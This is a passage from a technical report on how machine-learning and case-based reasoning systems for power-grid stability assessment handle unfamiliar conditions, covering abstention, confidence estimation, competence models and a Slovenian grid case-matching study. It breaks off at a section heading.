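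The test grid had nine buses and three generators. In the gradual case, the network trained on changes of up to 50% in each generator's power, then was tested on cuts of 50% to 70%. In the abrupt case, it trained on the loss of any of four lines and was tested on the loss of two others. Each network learned from 10,000 examples.

| Change | Largest rotor-angle error, familiar cases | Largest rotor-angle error, unfamiliar cases |
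|---|---|---|
| Generator power, varying starting condition | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Line outage, varying starting condition | 0.01 | 4.14 |

The error grew fivefold for generator power, where the predicted curves still followed the true ones fairly well, and about 400-fold for line outages. The network with the smaller error on familiar cases failed far worse on unfamiliar ones, so an engineer comparing the two on held-back data would have trusted the wrong one. The generator-power test was mild, however, because it began exactly where the training range ended and the grid stayed stable in every run. A load increase that pushes a grid over its stability limit could produce errors much more like those for line outages.

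A larger test suggests that gradual changes can also reduce a model's accuracy. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, trained a classifier on a 39-bus grid with loads between 80% and 120% of their normal level. It uses half a second of voltage measurements around a fault to predict whether the grid will stay stable. Its accuracy was 98.23% under familiar conditions, but fell to 89.51% with all loads at 130% and to 88.87% with one bus and its three lines disconnected.

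The classifier was still right about 90% of the time, but the share of unstable cases it labelled stable rose from 1.7% to between 9% and 10.5%, at least a fivefold increase in this dangerous error. An operator would need many cases with known outcomes to notice the decline from results alone.

### A fault nobody prepared for

Contingencies can be unfamiliar too. In their July 2026 study, Arowolo and colleagues used a tabular foundation model, a neural network that its developers had trained once on 100 million synthetic tables. For a new task, engineers give it a table of labelled examples instead of retraining it, and it predicts the labels for new rows.

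A classifier trained under one scenario has no information about another, so they add the scenario to the inputs. They describe each fault by the electrical distances from the faulted bus to eight reference buses, because a plain identification number for a new fault would have no relation to the old ones. The electrical distance between buses i and j is |zᵢᵢ + zⱼⱼ − zᵢⱼ − zⱼᵢ|, where the z values are impedances from the network's impedance matrix. The eight distances locate the fault on a continuous map, where a new fault may fall between familiar ones and the model can interpolate.

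Location alone can't distinguish two faults at the same bus that protection clears by opening different lines, so Arowolo and colleagues add eight numbers that describe how the distances change once the line has opened. On the 68-bus grid, they simulated 22 contingencies, then withheld either one contingency or every contingency at one bus. The table gives results after they added ten labelled examples of the new fault. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of secure cases classified correctly and the share of insecure cases classified correctly.

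| Fault | Balanced accuracy | Insecure cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Among the known contingencies | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| New contingency, ten examples | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| New location, ten examples | 80.0% | 78.2% |

The model missed about one insecure case in ten for known faults, and more than one in five for faults at a new location. Part of the difference may be due to having fewer examples, since the model had 26,400 to draw on in the first test and about 10,000 in the others. The "new contingency" test is also easier than it sounds, because 20 of the 22 contingencies share a bus with at least one other.

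Ten examples help because they show roughly how often the new fault causes instability, which varies widely between faults. One of the 22 faults left the grid stable in 99% of conditions and another in 9%. Without any examples, the model must rely on the pattern of the electrically closest known fault, and at a new location this was only slightly better than using an identification number.

Every simulation started from the same intact network, and only the line opened to clear the fault differed. Protection cleared every fault after 0.1 seconds. The results therefore don't show how the model performs when a line is already out before the fault or when a protection setting changes.

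### A perfect score on an unfamiliar grid

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues tried something more ambitious, using one model across different grids. An encoder turns any grid into lists of numbers describing its buses, its lines and the grid as a whole. They trained the encoder on 6,866 operating conditions from 67 families of grids by hiding some values and having it reconstruct them, then kept it fixed. A smaller neural network takes those numbers and a description of a fault and predicts whether the grid will become unstable. They trained this network on 23,250 simulated faults on two grids, one with 118 buses and one with 36.

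They tested it on new operating conditions of those grids and on 10,500 faults on a 39-bus grid. The encoder's training data included the 39-bus grid, but the smaller network had no stability labels from that grid.

| Grid | Stability labels in training | Accuracy | Unstable events recognised (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | Yes | 0.929 | 0.975 |
| 36-bus | Yes | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| 39-bus | No | 0.678 | 1.000 |

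Recall was highest, at 1.000, on the grid where the model failed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to predict instability for nearly every event there. A program that labeled every event "unstable" would also have a recall of 1.000, and its accuracy would equal the share of events that were unstable.

The two published figures imply that nearly all of the model's errors were stable events classified as unstable. At an accuracy of 0.678, it was wrong about some 3,380 of the 10,500 events, and it missed practically no unstable ones. If 60% of the events were unstable, for example, it recognised only about a fifth of the stable ones.

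Engineers watch recall of insecure cases most closely because a missed instability can end in a blackout. Arowolo and colleagues, who call this measure specificity, describe it as the most operationally critical. But a model that labels every case insecure would get a perfect score on it. Reporting the share of stable cases recognised as well would expose this problem.

False "unstable" answers can cause harm. If the policy triggers automatic action, they disconnect customers or generators unnecessarily. If every "unstable" leads to a full simulation instead, the operator loses only time, at least until the simulations queue up, but people soon stop acting on constant alarms. There is also no reason to expect the model to err in the same direction on the next unfamiliar grid. An older method that Arowolo and colleagues tested erred the opposite way on a fault that was insecure in only 1%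 of conditions, recognising just 3.1% of the insecure cases. High accuracy can hide this kind of error, since a model that always answered "secure" would be 99% accurate on that fault.

### Would better generalisation make detection unnecessary?

Nobody would need to know when a model had left its envelope if its answers were good everywhere, and some results point in that direction. Huang and colleagues also trained their system to calculate power flows, meaning the voltages and voltage angles in a grid that has settled. On a 70,000-bus grid absent from all of its training, the average angle error was about a tenth of a degree. Much of that accuracy came from repeatedly correcting the answer with the network's physical equations. Without those corrections, the average error was 13.8 degrees.

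Adaptation is also becoming faster. Simulating the ten examples of a new fault in the tabular study would take about two seconds. Yang and colleagues restored their classifier to 97.75% accuracy on the changed topology with 800 labelled cases. To reach 96%, their method needed 645 cases and 41 minutes of simulation and training, compared with more than eight hours for a new model.

Checking a policy over a wider range can also make a larger share of the alarms false. The detector in the earlier example missed 25% of departures and raised an alarm on 5% of ordinary cases, and 40 of every 1,000 cases were departures. Suppose engineers replace the policy with one they have checked over a wider range, so that only 4 in 1,000 cases are departures. For every 1,000 cases, the same detector would give 3 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Only one departure would go unnoticed instead of ten,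 and an operator could reasonably ask whether the alarm was still worth having.

Adaptation begins only after somebody has noticed the change, even if the simulation takes just two seconds. In the Delft study of extrapolation, Arowolo and colleagues retrained their network with 100 examples of the new line outages and cut its error about a hundredfold. They still doubted that the method would work in practice, because engineers must know which topologies to sample, and if they knew that in advance, they could have included them from the start. The 41 minutes in Yang's test also exceed the 30 minutes that NERC once gave operators to leave an unknown state.

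Adapting a model can move the envelope away from conditions it used to cover. When Yang and colleagues retrained their classifier in the ordinary way, it improved on the new topology but kept losing accuracy on the original one. Their own method avoided this, but anyone who updates a policy has to retest it under the old conditions before relying on it there.

Better models may also fail less often but more abruptly. On a 25,000-bus grid, opening one or two lines left the average angle error of Huang's power-flow system unchanged at 0.0038 degrees, while the largest error jumped from 0.072 to 28.4 degrees. The large errors came from one of the 56 single outages and two of the 56 double outages, which left a few buses only weakly connected to the rest of the grid. Averaging over thousands of buses hides these errors. An engineer can quickly catch a power-flow error by putting the answer back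 into the network's equations, but confirming a prediction that the grid is stable takes the simulation that the model was meant to replace.

Better generalisation still helps because it widens the range that engineers can validate and leaves fewer cases for a detector to catch. But engineers can only validate it on conditions they thought to test, and it doesn't help with changes that don't appear in the inputs. Arowolo and colleagues end their 2026 study by advising operators to validate the model's output before making a decision. Operators can't check every answer without losing the speed they wanted, so they need a way to pick out the answers that need checking.

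## Can matching to past cases show that no past case applies?

One way to identify doubtful answers is to check the stored cases behind them. This is easy in case-based reasoning, which takes every answer from a matching stored case. If no stored case resembles the present one, the match should be poor, and a poor match could serve as a warning.

### The cycle, and when it finds nothing

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. On the invented grid, the system retrieves the studied points whose flow and wind share are most like the live values, and reuses their outcome, "secure" or "insecure", as its answer. An engineer revises the answer by running a full simulation and correcting any mistake. The system then retains the simulated point in its archive.

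Revision is the only step that compares the answer with anything outside the archive, and a control room rarely has time for it before acting. If the system then stores its unrevised answers, it gradually fills the empty parts of its archive with guesses, and later cases in those parts appear to be well supported.

Matching to past cases assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006) report in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* that this holds on average for simple scenarios and that tests support it in many real domains. An assumption that holds on average is little help near a stability limit, where 840 MW may be secure and 860 MW insecure.

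The system's retrieval rule determines whether a search can return no cases. One common rule takes the k most similar cases, so it always returns something, however remote. Another takes every case whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so it may return an empty list, which gives the system a reason to abstain.

### A worked match

A common way to measure similarity is to compare two cases feature by feature and take a weighted average. For a live case x and a stored case y, one version is

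s(x, y) = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / rᵢ

where rᵢ is the studied range of feature i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Identical cases have a similarity of 1.

Take the unstudied combination of 950 MW and 55% wind. Suppose the two closest stored points are A, at 940 MW and 37% wind, which was insecure, and B, at 790 MW and 52% wind, which was secure. A differs from the live case by 1% of the flow range and 30% of the wind range, and B by 16% and 5%. With equal weights, the similarity to A is 1 − (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.845, and the similarity to B is 0.895. If the engineers require at least 0.90, the system abstains, as it should. Other weights give other verdicts:

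| Weight on flow | Weight on wind | Similarity to A (insecure) | Similarity to B (secure) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.895 | No match |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.932 | 0.862 | "Insecure" |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.758 | 0.928 | "Secure" |

The grid and the archive are the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold to 0.89 would also turn the first verdict into "secure".

An expert can set the weights, or a learning process can derive them from the archive. Learned weights may work well for prediction inside the envelope but poorly for detecting a departure from it. If wind share made little difference to the outcome at the studied points, a process that aims for accurate answers will give it a low weight. The system then finds a match for the unstudied combination, because the feature that makes it unusual hardly counts.

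### Distances between thousands of measurements

Averaging over thousands of features, such as the 11,452 values in each Slovenian grid state, can make all distances nearly equal. Suppose each feature is uniformly distributed over its range and independent of the others. Two random states then differ in any one feature by an average of 1/3 of its range, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 of the range. If the weights are equal, the distance, 1 − s, is the average of these differences over all d features, so its mean stays at 1/3 but its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.24/√d.

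With two features and 10,000 stored states, the nearest state is typically about 0.003 away, a hundred times closer than the average one. With 11,452 features, it is about 0.325 away, only 2% or 3% closer than the average. The nearest state is then hardly a better match than an average one, and a small shift in the threshold could change the system from answering everything to answering nothing.

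A change in a few features is also hard to detect because the distance is an average over all of them. If ten of the 11,452 values move across their entire range, the distance grows by less than 0.001, which is under half the standard deviation of ordinary distances. An opened line would be similarly hard to detect if its switch status were only one more value. Cerar and colleagues avoid this by comparing only states with the same lines switched in.

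Real measurements are correlated. Voltages at neighbouring substations rise and fall together, so thousands of values may vary like a much smaller number of independent ones, which makes it easier to tell similar cases from dissimilar ones by distance. Engineers can also select fewer features, but then the system can't detect changes in the ones they drop.

A related problem occurs with records made of many items that rarely overlap, such as the error logs of medical scanners. Cuddihy and Cheetham (1998) point out in their General Electric patent, *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match*, that dividing by the total weight of all possible items makes every similarity tiny. They suggest dividing only by the weight of the items relevant to the two cases.

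### From similarity to confidence

An operator cannot tell from a similarity of 0.895 how far to trust the answer. Cuddihy and Cheetham work this out separately for each stored case. They rank all other cases from most to least similar to it and go down the list. They mark a confidence of 1/N at the first case with the same solution, where N is the number of different solutions met so far, and a lower value whenever another solution appears. They then join these points with straight lines, ending at zero confidence for zero similarity. The confidence for a new case is the value on this graph at its similarity to the stored case.

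Suppose that the two points most similar to B are secure, at 0.97 and 0.95, and the next is insecure, at 0.91. Confidence in a match with B is 1 at similarities of 0.97 or higher and falls to 0.5 at 0.91. The live case, at 0.895, gets 0.49. Below that, confidence declines so slowly that a case with a similarity of only 0.60 would still get 0.33, because N never exceeds 2 when the only outcomes are "secure" and "insecure". The method suits scanner faults better, since many repairs are possible and each new one lowers the confidence further.

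The function also doesn't account for direction. B's stored neighbours all lie outside the empty corner of the archive, while the live case lies inside it, so their agreement with B is evidence only about cases outside that corner.

In other work, Cheetham derived confidence from the archive's own mistakes. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019), in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, follow this method:

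1. Choose some indicators of a good match, such as the similarity of the nearest case or the share of the k nearest cases that agree with the answer. A decision tree picks out those that best predict a correct answer.
2. Remove one case from the archive, solve it from the rest, and record the indicators and the error. Do this for every case.
3. For each indicator, fit a curve that gives the expected error at each value.
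4. Convert the error into confidence on a fixed scale. An error below 5% gives a confidence between 0.75 and 1, an error of 5% to 10% gives 0.5 to 0.75, and a larger error gives less than 0.5.
5. Average the results over the chosen indicators.

This is much closer to what an operator wants, provided that the archive contains enough poor matches to learn from. If every stored point has a neighbour at a similarity of 0.95 or more, removing one point at a time produces no examples at 0.60, so the curve there is an extrapolation. The confidence is then least reliable for poor matches, where operators need it most. The problem is worse for an archive recorded every few minutes, because each removed state leaves a nearly identical one behind.

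### Judging another model by the archive

Case matching could also provide a check on a more accurate model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Gates and colleagues trained a neural network and a simple case-matching system on the same data, then tried to rank the network's answers from most to least trustworthy. They measured success by the rank correlation between confidence and low error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

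On three of the four datasets, the case-matching system's confidence had almost no correlation with the network's errors, although it had been expected to be a good predictor by itself. A combined score did better. It gave a weight of 3 to agreement between the two systems' answers, 3 to the network's overall accuracy, 1.5 to an estimate of how much of the problem space the archive could solve, and 0.25 to the case-matching confidence.

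| Dataset | Cases | Network's accuracy | Correlation of the combined score with low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 209 | 23.7% | Weak to moderate |
| Student performance | 649 | 97.6% | Weak to moderate |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 9.4% | Very strong |
| SML | 4,137 | 70.2% | Very strong |

Two parts of this score, the network's accuracy and the archive's problem-solving range, can't affect the ranking because each is a single number for the whole system and shifts every case's score equally. Only agreement and confidence vary from case to case, and agreement has twelve times the weight. The useful signal therefore came mostly from whether two different methods gave similar answers.

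Checking whether the network disagrees with the matched case takes little compute, and on two datasets disagreement worked very well as a warning. But the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the results cover only errors inside the envelope. In an unstudied region, two systems trained on the same archive may well make the same mistake. On the invented grid, a network that extends the secure region smoothly into the empty corner would agree with a match to B.

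### What an archive can solve

The methods so far judge one match at a time. Competence models try to estimate in advance which problems an archive can solve at all. They use two sets, where C is the archive and T is the set of all future problems:

CoverageSet(c) = {t ∈ T : Solves(c, t)}

ReachabilitySet(t) = {c ∈ C : Solves(c, t)}

The coverage set of a stored case holds the problems it can solve, which is yet another use of the word "coverage". The reachability set of a problem holds the stored cases that can solve it. Nobody can list T, so Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, put the archive in its place:

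CoverageSet(c) = {c′ ∈ C : Solves(c, c′)}

ReachabilitySet(c) = {c′ ∈ C : Solves(c′, c)}

Suppose the invented grid's archive has four secure points at 20% wind, with flows of 300, 380, 460 and 700 MW, and that one point solves another if the outcome is the same and the flows differ by at most 100 MW. The 380 MW point solves itself and the 300 and 460 MW points. The 700 MW point solves only itself, and no other point solves it, so deleting it would permanently reduce what the system can solve. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, call such a case pivotal. The 300 and 460 MW points are auxiliary, because the 380 MW point solves every point that they solve.

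For a live case, the reachability set is the list of acceptable matches. At 580 MW it is empty, because the closest points are 120 MW away. In their own tests, Smyth and McKenna counted a stored case as solving a problem if the similarity between the two exceeded a threshold, so a competence model adds no new alarm for the live case. It is useful for showing engineers where the archive has few cases and which cases they need to keep.

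Smyth and Keane tested this on property valuation. Their archive of 50 cases could solve all 160 test problems. They then let the system learn new cases but capped the archive at 75, so once it was full, the system had to delete a case for each one it added. Deleting auxiliary cases first and pivotal cases last kept the success rate at 100%. Random deletion reduced it to 86%, and deleting the cases that saved the least computing effort reduced it to 80%.

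That last result shows a risk in pruning a grid archive. A stored state from a rare double outage may be the only case that applies when the outage happens again, even though it is seldom used. Deleting it shrinks the envelope, but a system that always returns the nearest case would still return one during that outage, even if none applies.

### Regions with no cases

Using the archive (C) in place of future problems (T) makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that the archive is representative of those problems. Smyth and Keane argue that this assumption holds in many domains, and acknowledge that their model is unreliable where it doesn't.

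The model can't be used to detect a region from which no case ever came, as the invented grid shows. Suppose each of the 200 stored points has a neighbour that solves it. The model then rates the archive as fully competent, because the test includes no cases from the corner above 800 MW and 40% wind. If a new wind farm puts the grid in that corner for 10% of the year, the estimate stays at 100% while the true figure falls towards 90%.

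Grid archives are often deliberately unrepresentative of normal operation. When engineers sample heavily near the stability boundary, as Giraud and colleagues did, the archive's estimated competence mostly describes conditions that are rare in practice. Leake and Wilson (2000) make the related point in *Remembering Why to Remember* that competence is not always a good predictor of performance, especially when some kinds of problem are much more common than others.

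Watson's university lecture slides, *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, describe a way to look for missing cases. Where two clusters of stored cases lie close together, the program builds a new case from the typical values along their facing edges. This can fill a gap between clusters, but not a region beyond the outermost ones. Watson also distinguishes gaps where nobody collected the cases from gaps where the combination is impossible. The archive looks the same either way. The engineers who left the corner empty believed that strong wind and heavy flow never coincided, so they would have classed it as impossible.

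A similarity threshold still works on the live case, and with equal weights the system abstains at 950 MW and 55% wind. But the engineers lose the advance warning and can no longer reliably forecast how often the system will abstain.

### Searching for doubtful problems in advance

Engineers can also invent problems that are not in the archive and see how the system copes. Mülâyim and Arcos, in *Exploring Dubious Future Problems*, automate this with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly selects, combines and slightly alters candidate solutions. Here each candidate is a possible future problem. The search favours problems with a low value of

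Fitness(p) = Confidence(p)² × SimilarityFactor(p)

where the similarity factor steers it away from problems too close to a stored case or to one it has already found. A second search then explores the surroundings of each doubtful problem.

Mülâyim and Arcos first tested their method on 100 animals, which the system sorted into seven classes by 16 features, such as feathers and number of legs. The first search found between 6 and 29 doubtful problems, depending on the run. With the same archive, population size and confidence threshold, the number rose from 6 to 21 when they let the program search farther from the stored cases. The count is therefore a poor measure of an archive's quality.

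In a second, more revealing test, described in *Understanding Dubious Future Problems*, Mülâyim and Arcos examined a system that chose moves for robot footballers from 68 stored game situations. Over 63 experiments, the first search found an average of 59 doubtful problems, and the second raised the average to 183. They sorted these problems by comparing the system's answer to each with the answers in neighbouring cases. Every experiment produced "strangers", problems where all the neighbours had one answer and the system gave another. The cause was a design choice that favoured teamwork, which led the system to propose a pass even where every nearby case called for an individual move. A competence model would not have exposed this, because the fault was in how the system used its cases.

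But the search is designed to exclude problems with no similar stored case. Mülâyim and Arcos reason that confidence there would be low anyway, so an expert would learn little from seeing them. In both tests they set the bounds of the search zone at similarities between 0.93 and 0.99. With the same bounds on the invented grid, the search would find doubtful cases near the stability limit but never reach the live case at 0.895.

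Widening the zone would bring in many irrelevant problems, and the generator can only create what its rules allow. In the animal test, the rules excluded creatures with both hair and feathers. Engineers who were sure that strong wind and heavy flow never coincide might make that a rule too, and the search would then never reach cases with both.

### Testing whether the archive still fits

Instead of assuming that the archive is representative, engineers can test it against new cases as they arrive. Lu, Zhang and Lu, in *Detecting Change via Competence Model*, merge a batch of new cases with the archive and group each case with those that can solve it or that it can solve. Every case in a sample carries the same weight, divided equally among the groups that contain it. The distance between two samples is

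d(S₁, S₂) = 2 max |S₁(A) − S₂(A)|

where A is any collection of groups and S(A) is the share of the sample's weight that falls in it.

Milk left out of a fridge illustrates this. In the archive, milk is good after 4 and 7 hours and bad after 12, 16, 19 and 21. After conditions change, a new batch has good milk at 8 and 15 hours and bad milk at 17. No stored case with the same outcome lies within five hours of the good milk at 15 hours, so it forms a group of its own. That group holds a third of the new batch's weight and none of the weight of an old sample made up of the cases at 4, 16 and 19 hours. The distance between the two samples is 2/3, and the calculation also shows where the change occurred.

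Lu and colleagues set the limit for a suspicious distance by drawing n pairs of random samples from the old archive and taking the largest distance within any pair. If nothing has changed, the new batch's distance should exceed this limit about once in n + 1 times. Their false-alarm rates fit this well, at just under 1% for n = 100 and around 10% for n = 10. Conformal tests apply similar reasoning to single cases.

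| Artificial test | n | Cases per batch | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change of rule | 100 | 100 | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| Sudden change, overlapping classes | 100 | 500 | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Sudden change, overlapping classes | 100 | 100 | 56.59% | 0.97% |
| Sudden shift of a boundary | 10 | 200 | 2.1% | 9.51% |
| Sudden shift of a boundary | 10 | 100 | 20.05% | 10.43% |
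| Gradual shift, first third | 10 | 100 | 77.32% | 10.74% |

The method missed very few sudden changes when batches were large. It missed more than half of the changes when classes overlapped and each batch had 100 cases. It did poorly on gradual change, and still missed 38% in the batch after the shift was complete. In a later version, Lu, Zhang and Lu report in *Concept drift detection via competence models* (2014) that the method also accurately located the affected parts of the archive in eight sets of experiments.

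This method does address the problem of representativeness, but slowly, because it needs the outcome of each new case, which on a grid means a full simulation. If engineers simulate one live state every 15 minutes, a batch of 100 takes 25 hours and a batch of 500 takes more than five days. At that pace the method can show that last year's archive no longer suits this year's grid, but it is far too slow to catch one unusual evening, which would supply only a few cases in the batch and would be over before anyone compared them with the archive.

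## How did a case-matching system that can abstain perform on a real grid?

A case-matching system does not have to wait for a batch of outcomes if it abstains whenever a live state has no proper match in its archive. In October 2026, Cerar and colleagues published a test of such a system on seven months of Slovenian grid records.

The system comes from a project that involved the Jožef Stefan Institute, the University of Ljubljana and the grid operator ELES from October 2023 to September 2026, according to the institute's *AI-ASSIST*. The original plan, described in the University of Ljubljana's *AI-based real-time assessment of power system stability (AI-ASSIST)*, was to simulate many past states, store the results in a central database and match the live state to it within milliseconds. The partners expected operating patterns to repeat "to some extent", and how well the design worked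 would depend on how much they did.

### The two archives

The Slovenian outcomes come from full simulations. *Assessing the dynamic stability of the Slovenian power system* (Škrlec, Lasnik and Rudež, 2026) describes the operator's tool as a detailed model of the Slovenian high-voltage grid joined to a simplified model of the surrounding network. The campaign attempted to simulate 5,136 states, roughly one an hour, between June 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 707 ended in errors and another 36 went missing, which left 4,393. The archive holds up to 172 simulated line short circuits for each state. Each pairing of a state and a fault is one record, and the archive has 322,823 records. Each record gives the critical clearing time and the critical generator, which is the one whose rotor had moved furthest from the weighted average of all the rotors when the grid lost stability.

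For comparison, Cerar and colleagues built a synthetic archive on the 39-bus test grid. They scaled the loads and generators at random, kept every line in service, and obtained 21,783 states with 1,044,797 records.

### From a live state to an estimate

The system goes through these steps:

1. **Match the topology.** It keeps only stored states that agree with the live one on all 907 line-status flags. If there are none, it abstains.
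2. **Find the nearest states.** It measures the distance across all the electrical measurements, after rescaling each to the same spread, and takes up to 100 of the closest states. No Slovenian topology has more than 38 states, so there it takes all of them.
3. **Sort by fault.** For each fault location it groups the stored outcomes by critical generator. If no retrieved state has an outcome for a location, it abstains on that fault.
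4. **Average.** A stored case at distance d gets a weight proportional to e⁻ᵈ. The system scales the weights in each group to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the clearing times.
5. **Choose a group.** For a single best estimate it uses the group with the largest total weight before scaling. For a safety screen it uses the lowest estimate in any group.

Suppose three stored cases at distances 1, 2 and 3 have clearing times of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 seconds. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the estimate is 0.28 seconds. At distances of 71, 72 and 73, the weights and the estimate would be the same, because the scaling cancels any distance common to all three. The total weight before scaling would fall almost to zero. The system reports that total but has no threshold below which it abstains. On the invented grid, the cold evening with 1,200 MW on the corridor would therefore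 get an ordinary-looking answer as long as the usual lines were in service.

### How often the archive had an answer

On the 39-bus grid, the system answered all but four records, or 99.9996%. This is weak evidence about abstention, because the topology never changes there and every stored state is always a candidate. On the Slovenian grid, it answered 73.47%, even though Cerar and colleagues let it use states recorded after the one in question. It answered 56.34% when it could use only earlier states, as in live use.

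The cause is in the switching data. The 4,393 archived states have 1,785 different topologies. Of these topologies, 1,049 occur only once, so 24% of the archived states can never have a match. In live use, the first state with each topology has no match, which leaves 59.37% of states that can be matched once those 1,785 are excluded.

| States the system may use | What the figure counts | Share |
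|---|---|---|
| All others, earlier or later | Records answered | 73.47% |
| Earlier states only | Records answered | 56.34% |
| Earlier states only | States with a topology match | 59.37% |
| An archive frozen at a cutoff date | Later states with a topology match | 0 to 2.84% |

The last row comes from a separate audit that checked only timestamps and switching data, at nine cutoff dates spread evenly over the seven months. Operating patterns repeat, as the project expected, but mostly within hours, so a frozen archive is almost useless here. Among topologies that occur more than once, the median time from first to last appearance is three hours. Even for the 53 topologies with ten or more states, the median is 14 hours. Fewer than 1% of topologies came back after a gap of more than a day.

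An archive that grows every hour can use those bursts if the simulations for each new state finish before the next state arrives. Under that rule, accuracy fell much less than the answer rate. On the records the system could answer either way, the average error rose by 10%, from 0.048 to 0.053 seconds, and the median error stayed at 0.010 seconds.

Grids outside Slovenia also switch frequently. Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023), in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, counted 137 changes of line status in 24 hours on a grid in the eastern United States with about 17,000 lines. Spread evenly, that is nearly three changes per half-hourly snapshot, so an exact match would rarely last an hour. A looser comparison gives groups that last longer. Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual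 Transmission System*, grouped six months of snapshots from a US utility by the similarity of their connections, and one topology was dominant from mid-July to mid-August. However, they grouped the snapshots to estimate voltages, and states similar enough for that may still differ in stability.

### What the screen sent to full simulation

Cerar and colleagues tested the system as a screen with a threshold of 200 milliseconds. They took the threshold from *A Decision Support Tool for Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Pertl, Weckesser and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that protection equipment will clear a fault within that time. A state counts as unsafe if any of its simulated faults has a shorter critical clearing time. By this definition, 62.37% of the Slovenian states were unsafe. But the grid would have survived every simulated fault if protection cleared faults in 100 milliseconds,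 so the percentage doesn't mean that ELES ran its grid in danger for most of the year.

The screen caught 97.52% of the unsafe states and referred 81.27% of all states. In whole numbers, those rates work out as follows:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 2,672 | 898 | 3,570 |
| Not referred | 68 | 755 | 823 |
| Total | 2,740 | 1,653 | 4,393 |

The system caught 97.52% of the unsafe states while referring 81.27% of all states to the operator. Referring the same share at random would catch 81.27% of the unsafe states, so the system did about 16 percentage points better than chance. It spared the operator 823 full assessments, but one in twelve of those 823 states was unsafe. On the 39-bus grid, the same rule caught 94.47% of the unsafe states while referring only 27.49% of all states, slightly more than the 27.1% that were unsafe.

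Missing estimates account for 1,771 of the Slovenian referrals at any threshold. The screening test let the system use later states, so in live use more estimates would be missing and the workload would probably be even higher.

The clearing times may be too optimistic. Each simulation stops four seconds after the fault begins, so it misses generators that swing apart later. Cerar and colleagues point out that this would affect both the recorded outcomes and the estimates averaged from them, and an unsafe state could then pass the screen without being counted as a miss.

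Cerar and colleagues also ran the screen with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. This method never abstains. When they set its cutoff so that it referred as many states as the matching system, it caught 96.42% of the unsafe states, against 96.82% for matching on the same data. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, so abstention brought no measurable gain in catching unsafe states. Abstention could still be useful if operators make better decisions when they know that an answer has no precedent, but Cerar and colleagues did not test that.

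### Did it abstain on the right cases?

Over the seven months, 510 of the 907 line flags changed, all of them for lines in neighbouring countries. None of the 254 flags for Slovenian lines changed. The case-matching system therefore abstained on a quarter of the records because of switching abroad, in the part of the network that the simulation tool represents least precisely.

Surprisingly, no Slovenian line was out of service in any of the 4,393 states. Unexpected topologies caused some of the 707 failed runs, so the archive may have lost the states in which the domestic grid looked unfamiliar. Cerar and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving states may be the ones most favourable to exact matching.

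The answer rate also depends heavily on which flags have to agree:

| Flags that must agree | Different configurations | States with an earlier match |
|---|---|---|
| All lines and generators | 4,281 | 2.55% |
| All lines (the system as tested) | 1,785 | 59.37% |
| Slovenian lines and loads | 1 | 99.98% |

With the same archive, the first rule would make the system abstain on nearly everything, and the last would make it answer nearly everything. Cerar and colleagues tried all three rules on the same data and chose the middle one, but they did not confirm the choice on a separate set.

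Switching lines abroad changes the power flows inside Slovenia, which is a physical reason to include foreign lines. To see whether this matters, Cerar and colleagues compared pairs of states with the same topology to pairs with different topologies, at similar distances in the electrical measurements. Among the closest pairs, clearing times for the same fault differed by an average of 0.028 seconds when the topology was the same and 0.029 seconds when it was different. The two averages were also within about 5% of each other in the next three distance bands. They were further apart in the last band, but there the pairs with different topologies were also much more distant in their measurements. Once two states have similar flows and voltages, a matching topology seems to add very little.

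Removing the filter gave a similar result. In three samples of 300 states, the average error fell by 6% to 9%, and the errors at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles also fell. Only the largest error rose, by 4.5% to 22%. An operator might well accept a slightly worse average to avoid a rare large mistake, but each maximum comes from a single record, so this is weak evidence that the filter prevents such mistakes. The comparison also includes only records that get an estimate both with and without the filter. It therefore leaves out the records where the filter abstains, and an operator most needs to know how wrong the unfiltered system would be on those.

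The filter makes the system abstain when a foreign line opens, but it ignores generator commitment, meaning which machines are switched on, which seems to matter more. Among 10,697 sampled pairs of states that the filter treats as compatible, 98.80% differed in commitment, typically in 11 of the 123 generators whose on/off status ever changed. For the same fault and critical generator, clearing times differed by an average of 0.058 seconds in those pairs, compared with 0.021 seconds in pairs whose commitment agreed. Only 128 pairs agreed, and they were probably alike in load as well, so the gap may overstate the effect of commitment, but the filter is still probably checking the wrong thing.

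Of the 237,168 records that received an estimate, 31,735 (13%) had no real precedent, because none of the retrieved cases for that fault involved the generator that turned out to be critical. The published averages imply an error of about 0.10 seconds on these records, compared with 0.042 seconds on the other answered ones. The system can't abstain on them because nobody knows the critical generator until the simulation has run, and an operator would see nothing unusual about them.

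### How much it relied on the last few hours

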